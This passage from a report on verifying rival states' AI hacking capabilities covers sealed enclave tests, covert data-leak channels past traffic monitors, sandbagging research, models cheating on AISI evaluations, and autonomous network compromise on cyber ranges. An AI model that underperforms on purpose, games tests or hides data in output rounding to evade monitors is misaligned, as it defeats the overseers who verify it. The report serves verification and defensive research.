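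Sampling also fails if the owner leaves work out of the log. Cankaya and colleagues propose fitting a device to every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world, to record everything that enters or leaves. Each device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stores the traffic itself for later checks. If the owner used a different model to attack a foreign network from this cluster, the commands would pass through a device and the verifier would receive their hashes.

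Two rival states would normally argue over who builds such a device. The proposal avoids this by letting each side monitor the other's equipment. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can confirm that it consists only of hashes. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the owner's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. Unlike an enclave, this design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

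The owner might also try to smuggle information out in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the timing of messages or unused fields in their headers. The device therefore sends messages at fixed intervals and overwrites the unused fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the combined number.

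Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest remaining leak is through the model's output. Because of the same rounding, the checkers have to accept small differences when they re-run a model, and the owner could use these differences to hide a message of about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 million bits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for one of its models.

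Even a slow leak could matter for hacking. An owner could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking occasional hardware failures and choosing when each one occurred. That is too slow to copy a model, but it is fast enough to send a two-kilobyte description of a software flaw in about 16 days. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out every other route, including radio signals and power lines, and it covers only clusters that the owner has declared.

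### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It has a large effect on hacking scores. AISI worked with the security company Irregular to give models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

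On a test of 40 tasks, that would be the difference between solving 2 tasks and solving 12. AISI found that the success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, which is about two tasks in this example. A pass mark of 20 therefore means little unless the two sides also agree on a budget. The earlier calculations assumed 100,000 tokens per task, which would be far too low for a leading model. A realistic budget makes the cryptographic methods even less feasible.

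AISI often measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed a cyber range called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's two cyber ranges, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill.

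These scores are still lower limits. McFadyen and colleagues ran ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. The researchers deliberately used simple software around the models, so a determined attacker could probably do better. AISI sometimes keeps budgets low on purpose. It capped its narrower tasks at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a maximum task length. Such a cap may be sensible for comparing models, but it makes the test a poor measure of what a rival's model can do.

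On five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores, by 6 to 17 percentage points on average. On one set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Real attackers usually get this feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in.

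Further improvement can take little computing power. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an attacker could raise an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 GPU and no outside help.

A thorough test is still affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 40 tasks would cost about $2,000.

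Simple mistakes can affect scores more than budgets do. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security quiz that limited answers to five tokens. The service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 questions, and the scoring program treated its error messages as answers. The model scored 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

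Anyone who read a few of those replies would have noticed the problem at once, but a sealed test that prints only "no" would hide it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives such bugs as one reason to read what models did instead of relying on pass rates. Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The owner and verifier can catch some faults by including a few tasks that any competent model should solve, and by rehearsing the whole test on a public model whose ability they both know.

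### Deliberate underperformance

Testers who do all this may still get a low score because the model is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. An owner might train a model to do this, a flawed training method might cause it, or a model might do it without anyone intending it. Sandbagging casts doubt on a "no" but not on a "yes", since a model can't pretend to have skills it lacks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well experts can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It read the models' answers, tried different prompts, and measured activity inside the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly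 flagging all three that had not underperformed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Further training was much better at restoring hidden ability than at showing which models had hidden it. Training on a single correct example from a test brought both underperforming models back to full strength on that test, but training on examples from other tests was unreliable. Some models that had not hidden any ability also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

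For the hacking test, it doesn't much matter why the score goes up, because the verifier wants to know whether the model can solve 20 tasks, and an attacker could give it the same training. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers focus for now on removing underperformance rather than trying to detect it.

Methods that examine a model's internals are less dependable. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), detectors that read a model's internal activity work differently from one model to the next and often miss kinds of deception they weren't built for. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its internal methods require access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already bring out hidden ability through ordinary training.

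The verifier in a sealed test never gets the weights, but the enclave has them, so software that both sides have approved could apply each method there.

| Method | Access it needs | How a sealed test could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's attempts | full transcripts | a second model reads them inside the enclave and reports only faults from an agreed list |
| Measuring internal activity | weights, and similar models for comparison | approved code takes the measurements, but the result may be hard to interpret |
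| Further training | weights, extra memory and solved examples | the enclave trains a copy, tests it, and releases only the yes-or-no answer |

Further training is the most promising of these. The verifier could write 45 tasks instead of 40 and supply full solutions to five of them. The enclave would train a copy of the model on those five, test both the original and the copy on the other 40, and print "yes" if either solved at least 20. The owner might object to creating a better hacking model, but the copy would disappear when the enclave shut down. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support such tests, though they expect that agreeing on which code may run and what the evaluators may learn will be complicated.

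Taylor and colleagues point out that a model with its own style of reasoning may get worse when it learns from someone else's solutions. The alternative is to reward the model for its own successful attempts. This suits hacking because a program can check whether an attack worked, but it takes much more computing time.

Their results may also be too optimistic for the test between rivals. Both underperforming models came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers warn that real cases may resist training better. An owner could also prepare its model for any training recipe it had approved. Scher and Thiergart write that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out enough of a very advanced model's abilities. A "no" is therefore better evidence after further training than without it, but it isn't proof.

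### Models that nobody declared

Even a perfect test describes only the model that the owner submits. In August 2026, OpenAI had models in public use that it had rated "High" for cyber risk, the level below "Critical". At the same time, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. An accurate test of OpenAI's best public model that month would have missed Astra's possible higher risk. OpenAI disclosed this risk itself, but a state with a secret hacking programme would have strong reasons to hide a similar model.

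Most proposals try to account for computing power, because the chips needed to train a trillion-parameter model are much harder to hide than its weights file, which fits on an ordinary disk. The owner declares its chips and what each one did, inspectors check a sample of those claims, and the two sides work out how much computing time remains unexplained.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, 200,000 remain unexplained. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 54-day period in which Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, or about 21 million chip-hours, to train its Llama 3 model. The unexplained time is about 1% of that, too little to train a comparable model from scratch. But it is 25,000 times the eight chip-hours that Wei and colleagues needed for their improvement. Accounting for computing power can therefore limit large-scale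 secret training, but it can't rule out a secretly improved version of the model the verifier just tested.

It also misses models that the owner didn't train. A state can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, or steal a closed one. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months, though AISI warns that open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. Running a finished model takes little hardware, since eight NVIDIA B200 chips can hold one with a trillion parameters.

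The accounts are useful only if they cover all the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They consider tracking new chips manageable because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the necessary high-speed memory, and only one company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines.

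Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of the system to fail.

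Research can be even harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent to develop. Scher calls that amount effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them.

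Intelligence agencies can look for signs that a country has a better model than the one it declared. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work for models in wide economic or military use. They say models used for cyber operations or AI development may be difficult to detect, which would include an undeclared model that is better at hacking.

People may reveal what instruments miss. Scher's list of ways to find secret projects includes protected channels for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, interviews with researchers, and inspections at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets its members demand such inspections anywhere in another member state, although none has ever done so. Scher also suggests having several employees from different parts of an organization regularly sign statements that it is obeying the rules. In the hacking test, at least five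 such employees could sign a dated declaration that the committed model was the strongest the owner had. If a whistleblower later produced an older, stronger model, the declaration would be evidence of a deliberate lie. It would be weaker evidence in a state that could punish anyone who refused to sign.

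## Who approves a question, and what the trials showed

Whichever machine runs the hacking test, both sides must first agree on what the test will do. One side has to turn the question into a program, the other has to check that the program reveals only the agreed answer, and both need a record of what they approved. The framework calls this work flow governance, and OpenMined's software library, PySyft, handles it. Organizations used PySyft in three trials between 2023 and 2026, each resembling the hacking test more closely than the last.

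### How a question gets approved

PySyft is free and works with Python, a common programming language. Each organization keeps its secret files on its own server, which OpenMined calls a Datasite. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how a researcher proposes a question remotely, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's system.

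The researcher therefore has to write a program for files they are not allowed to open. PySyft makes this possible with mock assets, which have the same structure as the real files but invented contents. In the hacking test, these would be a toy model and harmless tasks, such as copying a word into a file. Both sides could use them to find ordinary bugs before the sealed run.

Once the code works on the mock files, the researcher submits it with a set of policies. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) divides these into input, output and runtime policies. In the hacking test, the input policy could name the committed weights and the 40 tasks. The output policy could limit the result to a single word and name its recipients, and the runtime policy could fix the computing budget and the number of attempts. Staff on each side review the code and policies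 separately and sign what they approve. The enclave then runs the signed code on the real files and sends the result to the named recipients.

PySyft lets the parties send the result to one of them or to both. If only the verifier received it, the verifier could tell its allies "yes" when the result was "no", and the owner would have no proof of the lie. Both sides also get a shared log of every action in the project. For example, the log would show if the owner had started the test twice and stopped it both times before it finished.

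### Code that stays partly hidden

Reviewers need to read what they approve, but the scheme in *Double Blind Evals* lets each side black out sensitive lines of code if those lines call only harmless functions from an agreed list. Trask and colleagues can draw up this list because AI developers everywhere build their models from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The functions in these libraries are public even if a company keeps secret how it combines them.

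Reviewers can therefore sort the functions by what they can do, and leave out any that could send data over a network, such as one that starts a server. A tool called syft-restrict then checks the hidden lines against the list, and the other side reads the rest of the code.

The verifier's scoring code needs a stricter list. It runs on the same machine as the weights, so it must not be able to copy them into the result either.

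The list protects secrets, but it does not prevent the owner from rigging the test. Hidden code built entirely from permitted multiplications could still spoil the model's replies whenever a prompt mentions an exploit, without the check detecting it. One remedy is for the owner to commit to its hidden code along with the weights, and to use the same code whenever it deploys the model. If the verifier could check that the owner did so, sabotaging the test would also impair the model's hacking in real use.

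### Dailymotion's recommendations, 2023

The first trial grew out of a 2019 terrorist attack in which a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Governments and internet companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments against extremist content online, including one to review whether recommendation algorithms lead people towards such content. Outside researchers could help, but the companies worried about their users' privacy and their own trade secrets. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to back OpenMined's work on a technical solution.

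*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's case study on the British government's website, describes how OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies. The first gathered basic statistics on both data sets so the others could plan their projects. The work ended in November 2023.

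Beers and Toner describe one study in detail. Dailymotion loaded a table onto a secure server. The table showed each video's title and tags, and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion also gave the researchers mock data. The researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured videos with high scores for suggestiveness, and sent their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

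Differential privacy protected individual users. Each company set a privacy budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically. According to Beers and Toner, the arrangement also spared both sides an extensive legal review.

The trial gave the researchers little protection against a dishonest company. Dailymotion chose the data, ran the server and knew the question before it ran the code. Beers and Toner list safeguards against deleted records and substituted models as possible features of future versions. Under the same arrangement, the owner of a hacking model could read the 40 tasks and run them on any model. Dailymotion also approved a fairly mild question whose answer turned out in its favour, so the trial provides little evidence of how a company would treat a question it expected to be embarrassing.

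### GPT-2 and five rows of biology, 2024

The second trial simulated a secret on each side. OpenMined worked with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to find out whether two organizations could jointly approve and run a test without showing each other their files. The trial used harmless public stand-ins, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

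Each organization ran a Datasite on its own small cluster. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 chip. Services from Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. To connect the three, each organization had to change its firewall rules to let in traffic from a named outside party. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the data set, and the researcher could see the full design of the model.

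The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the computation and get the result. They spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the files to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. Reading and discussion took up the rest, about 96% of the time. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the files were in the enclave. That is compatible with 71 seconds but suggests a much slower process, and the participants' own figure is the better one.

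Reviewing a serious test would probably take far longer than twenty-eight minutes, because the reviewers in this trial had a short program, a familiar model and no real secrets to lose. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also meant to judge the trial by how long each organization took to get internal permission to take part, but they give no figure. Participants found so much technical detail tiring and asked for something like the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection. Such a symbol would suit routine tests, but two rivals would presumably want as much detail as possible.

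### A secret model and unreleased prompts, 2026

Real secrets on both sides came with the third trial, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced for Google DeepMind in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret although the public can use it. Two outside organizations tested it separately:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts tried to get harmful answers on subjects such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, self-harm and violent crime.
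- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The test machine was in Google's cloud and had an Intel processor and one H100. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave, and PySyft managed the submission and approval of code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

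AVERI's staff, however, decrypted the replies and judged them by hand, so the trial hid the test from the company but not the model's output from the evaluator. That hardly matters for a model that anyone can pay to use, but with a secret hacking model, the evaluator would receive the full text of all 40 attacks. The published set-up also reveals information about Gemini's size. If the whole model was in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters.

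Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection. First, Google's software for running Gemini uses some proprietary functions, and the team judged that rewriting it with only public ones was too large a job for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions could not cover the code it could not see. The team told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Third, outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, although its source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process.

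These gaps are worse together because all three require trust in the same company. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that nobody else could inspect and checked the attestation. An enclave should protect an evaluator unless the machine's operator and the chip's maker collude, but here a dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help. There is no sign that Google did anything wrong, and it had little motive to steal a few safety prompts. The trial is good evidence that two cooperative organizations can work this way, but only weak evidence that the setup would protect an evaluator from an owner who wants to cheat.

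The technical report gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts. Scores on a few public prompts would have let readers compare the model's behaviour inside the enclave with its behaviour through Google's ordinary API.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dailymotion and LinkedIn | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Outsider | four researchers | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
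| Owner's side | real recommendation data | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Outsider's side | questions, which the owner could read | five public rows, as a stand-in | unreleased prompts |
| Machine | the owner's server | enclave in Microsoft's cloud | enclave in Google's cloud |
| Result | statistics with added noise | sent to one researcher | replies that AVERI's staff scored |

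### Are the research problems solved?

Beers and Toner wrote after the 2024 trial that the largest models would still need significant engineering work but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". They concluded that companies could no longer cite privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. OpenMined had said much the same of the 2023 trial, but its case study warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks as an early funder.

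The 2026 trial supports them to some extent. Going from a public model and five public questions to a commercial model and a benchmark that no model had seen took less than two years. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of computing speed. Most of the problems OpenMined lists from its pilots are also practical, such as what to do when two organizations update their software at different times.

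But some of the remaining problems seem to need more research. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages could leak facts about the model, and that this still needed study. The 2026 trial avoided the problem by using one chip. The list of permitted functions, which is supposed to make hidden code safe, did not cover all of Gemini's code. NIST's *Announcement* (March 2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI, had signed an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations, which suggests that the research is unfinished.

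Researchers also published the cheap physical attacks on enclaves after Beers and Toner made their claim. The claim therefore seems right for a company and an evaluator who broadly trust each other and want protection against accidents and curious employees. It does not hold for the hacking test, where the owner may be an intelligence agency with the machine in its own building.

### The owner's veto

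Every PySyft trial so far has let the owner refuse any question. An owner can also refuse without saying so, by repeatedly asking for changes to the code or by leaving the request in a queue, since PySyft lets reviewers work at their own pace. The party that hosts the enclave can switch it off during the run. The shared log makes such delays visible, but it can't force anyone to answer.

An API gives the owner even more control. OpenMined's case study points out that a company decides which kinds of audit its API supports, and can turn down anything else as too expensive to build. With PySyft, a researcher can propose any program that runs on the mock files. To block one, the owner has to refuse that particular question, which is harder to justify in public than a missing feature.

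The veto lets an owner reject both code and questions, and these two powers could be separated. An owner has a good reason to reject code that would leak its model's weights, and no outsider knows better what its secrets are. It has a much weaker claim to decide whether anyone may ask if its model can break into other people's computers. A law could leave the power over code with the owner and give the power over questions to a public body. Beers and Toner cite a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would work roughly this way for social media. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, would vet research projects, and companies would have to provide the internal information that approved projects needed.

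In the hacking test, a regulator would approve the question about 20 of the 40 tasks, and the owner could object only to the code. The owner might then call every version of the code unsafe, so the law would also need a deadline and an independent expert to settle disputes. The law should also cover failed runs. For example, the two sides could repeat an interrupted test once, and the regulator could treat a second interruption as a "yes". Otherwise, an owner who expected a bad result would have a reason to interrupt the test.

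Beers and Toner also recommend a legal safe harbour to protect auditors from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. This would help researchers who test public models without permission, but it can't make the owner of a secret model answer questions. A legal duty to answer could, but only for owners subject to the law, which excludes foreign governments.

### A trusted auditor instead

A company can also let a few outsiders see its secrets and trust them to report only their conclusions. The most thorough outside assessments of leading AI companies worked this way in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it gives selected evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. The evaluators should be experts who hold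 no shares in the company.

The best example is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. In October 2026 it assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

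No sealed test could have produced that judgement. An enclave runs a program that both sides approved in advance, and nobody can write a program that decides whether a long safety argument is convincing. Unlike a system that answers a single fixed question, a human reader can also notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

The review had weaknesses that structured transparency is meant to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, so they could not know what the document left out. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments and altered no conclusions. But readers have only METR's and Anthropic's statements as evidence of this.

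The terms for outside evaluators were changing at the time. On 13 October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that the team's six members had company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

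The first results of this closer access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The owner could therefore still veto the release of evidence, but could no longer veto the question or the conclusion.

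Readers of that assessment get an answer without the underlying data, as structured transparency promises, but they get no proof and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Its record suggests that it doesn't simply endorse what a company says. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

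Not everyone is satisfied with such arrangements. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access produces useful results. An auditor with employee-like access is also a new holder of the secret, which brings back the recursive oversight problem. Unlike an enclave, which no longer holds the weights once it shuts down, the six people will remember what they saw at Anthropic.

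For the hacking test, an auditor and an enclave could make up for each other's weaknesses. The enclave would hold the weights and the 40 tasks and produce the score. The auditor would work inside the owner's offices, read the proprietary code that the verifier may not see, and check which model the owner's staff actually use. It could also read the model's attempts at a few tasks that the verifier was willing to give up, to look for bugs and deliberate failures. It would then report only whether it had found a fault from an agreed list. The auditor would never need a copy of the weights or the rest of the tasks, so a dishonest auditor could do less damage. Such an auditor could have helped AVERI in the Gemini trial, where someone had to take Google's uninspected code on trust.

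## Running a cyber test on a hidden model

The Gemini trial used a list of prompts, so the enclave only had to pass each one to the model and collect the reply. A hacking test also has to run what the model writes. To break into a mock web server, a model might scan the server, read the result, try a password, fail, and write a small program to try something else. It can do this only as an agent, which is a model connected to software, called a harness, that runs its commands on a computer and returns the results. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a ranking of models by hacking ability from the consultancy Booz Allen, treats cyber risk as depending on the combination of model, harness, tools and autonomy, not just the model.

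The agent also needs something to attack. The simplest targets are capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a program or machine and find a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI first adapted public exercises of this kind, but found that they were unrealistic, too simple, and didn't represent well how defenders monitor a network. AISI then began building cyber ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

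Ranges matter because a real attack is a chain of steps. Booz Allen divides it into seven stages: scouting the network, getting in, securing a foothold, stealing credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective, usually control of the whole network. A model that got through each stage 90% of the time, with no second tries, would complete all seven only 48% of the time. Forty separate tasks wouldn't test whether a model could complete the chain or recover when a step failed, so the verifier could replace some of them with runs on a range.

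A program can do the scoring, whereas AVERI's staff had to judge Gemini's replies by hand. The verifier hides a long random string on the machine that the agent is supposed to reach, and a run counts as a success if the agent submits that string. The two sides also have to agree on a budget for each run and the number of runs. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will probably fail a single run, but it will fail ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Real attackers can often try again, so success in at least one of ten runs is a better pass mark than success in most runs.

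### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through a network where nobody deliberately planted one.

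Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
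|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed every time in less than 5% of such tests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

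Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. For a test between states, this is the right choice, because a state can remove the safeguards from its own model. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

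In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder reports that the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for the model to find, and the model starts with access to the network.

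Seven months after that first success, two models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route. AISI can't quantify how much harder it is, and the setup error made the two starting points more alike than AISI had planned. AISI also hasn't tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we can't tell from this result whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

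### Where the range would sit

A sealed test has to connect the model to the range without exposing either. If the range stayed at the verifier's office, the verifier could read every command the model sent, and a cable would connect the machine holding the weights to the outside world. Putting the range in the same enclave as the model would avoid both problems, but the model would then be attacking simulated machines running on the same computer as its weights. If it broke out of one, it might be able to change its own files.

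Running the cyber range on a separate server in the same locked room is better. The range needs no GPUs, so an ordinary processor with an enclave can run it. The verifier encrypts the range and sends it to that enclave. The range's enclave and the model's enclave check each other's attestations before they connect.

The connection between them seems to conflict with the rules in *Double Blind Evals*. The owner's hidden code may use only functions that can't send data anywhere, but a hacking agent has to send commands over a network. The solution is to keep the network functions out of the hidden code and put them in the harness, which both sides can read. A single command would then travel as follows:

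1. The owner's hidden code runs the model and returns its text to the harness.
2. The harness picks out the command and sends it over an encrypted link to the range.
3. An attack computer inside the range, with standard hacking tools, runs the command.
4. The harness receives the output as plain text and adds it to the model's next prompt.
5. When the agent submits the hidden string or uses up its budget, the scoring program records a success or failure and resets the range for the next run.

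The model's side needs far more hardware than the one H100 used in the 2026 trial. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to grow well beyond a trillion parameters. A model with three trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need the memory of 38 H100s, or of two or three servers with eight B200s each, plus more memory to hold the text of a long run. It would also need either encrypted links between servers, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step, or a protected rack such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system.

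Long runs are another difficulty. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours, one after another, would take about eight days, and twelve of 42.6 hours would take three weeks. The inspectors who sealed the server would have to watch it throughout. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, 10 to 13 November, so some of its runs must have overlapped. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises hosting for many ranges at once. A sealed site could do the same, but it would need a separate copy of the range for each simultaneous run.

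A setup error like AISI's would also be more serious in a sealed test, because nobody could read the commands and notice that the model had started with too much access. The enclave would print "yes" even though the model had passed an easier test than the one both sides approved. To prevent this, the range could run a check before each test, such as confirming that the attack computer can't reach the internal systems, and report "invalid" if the check fails.

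### What stops the agent from reaching outside

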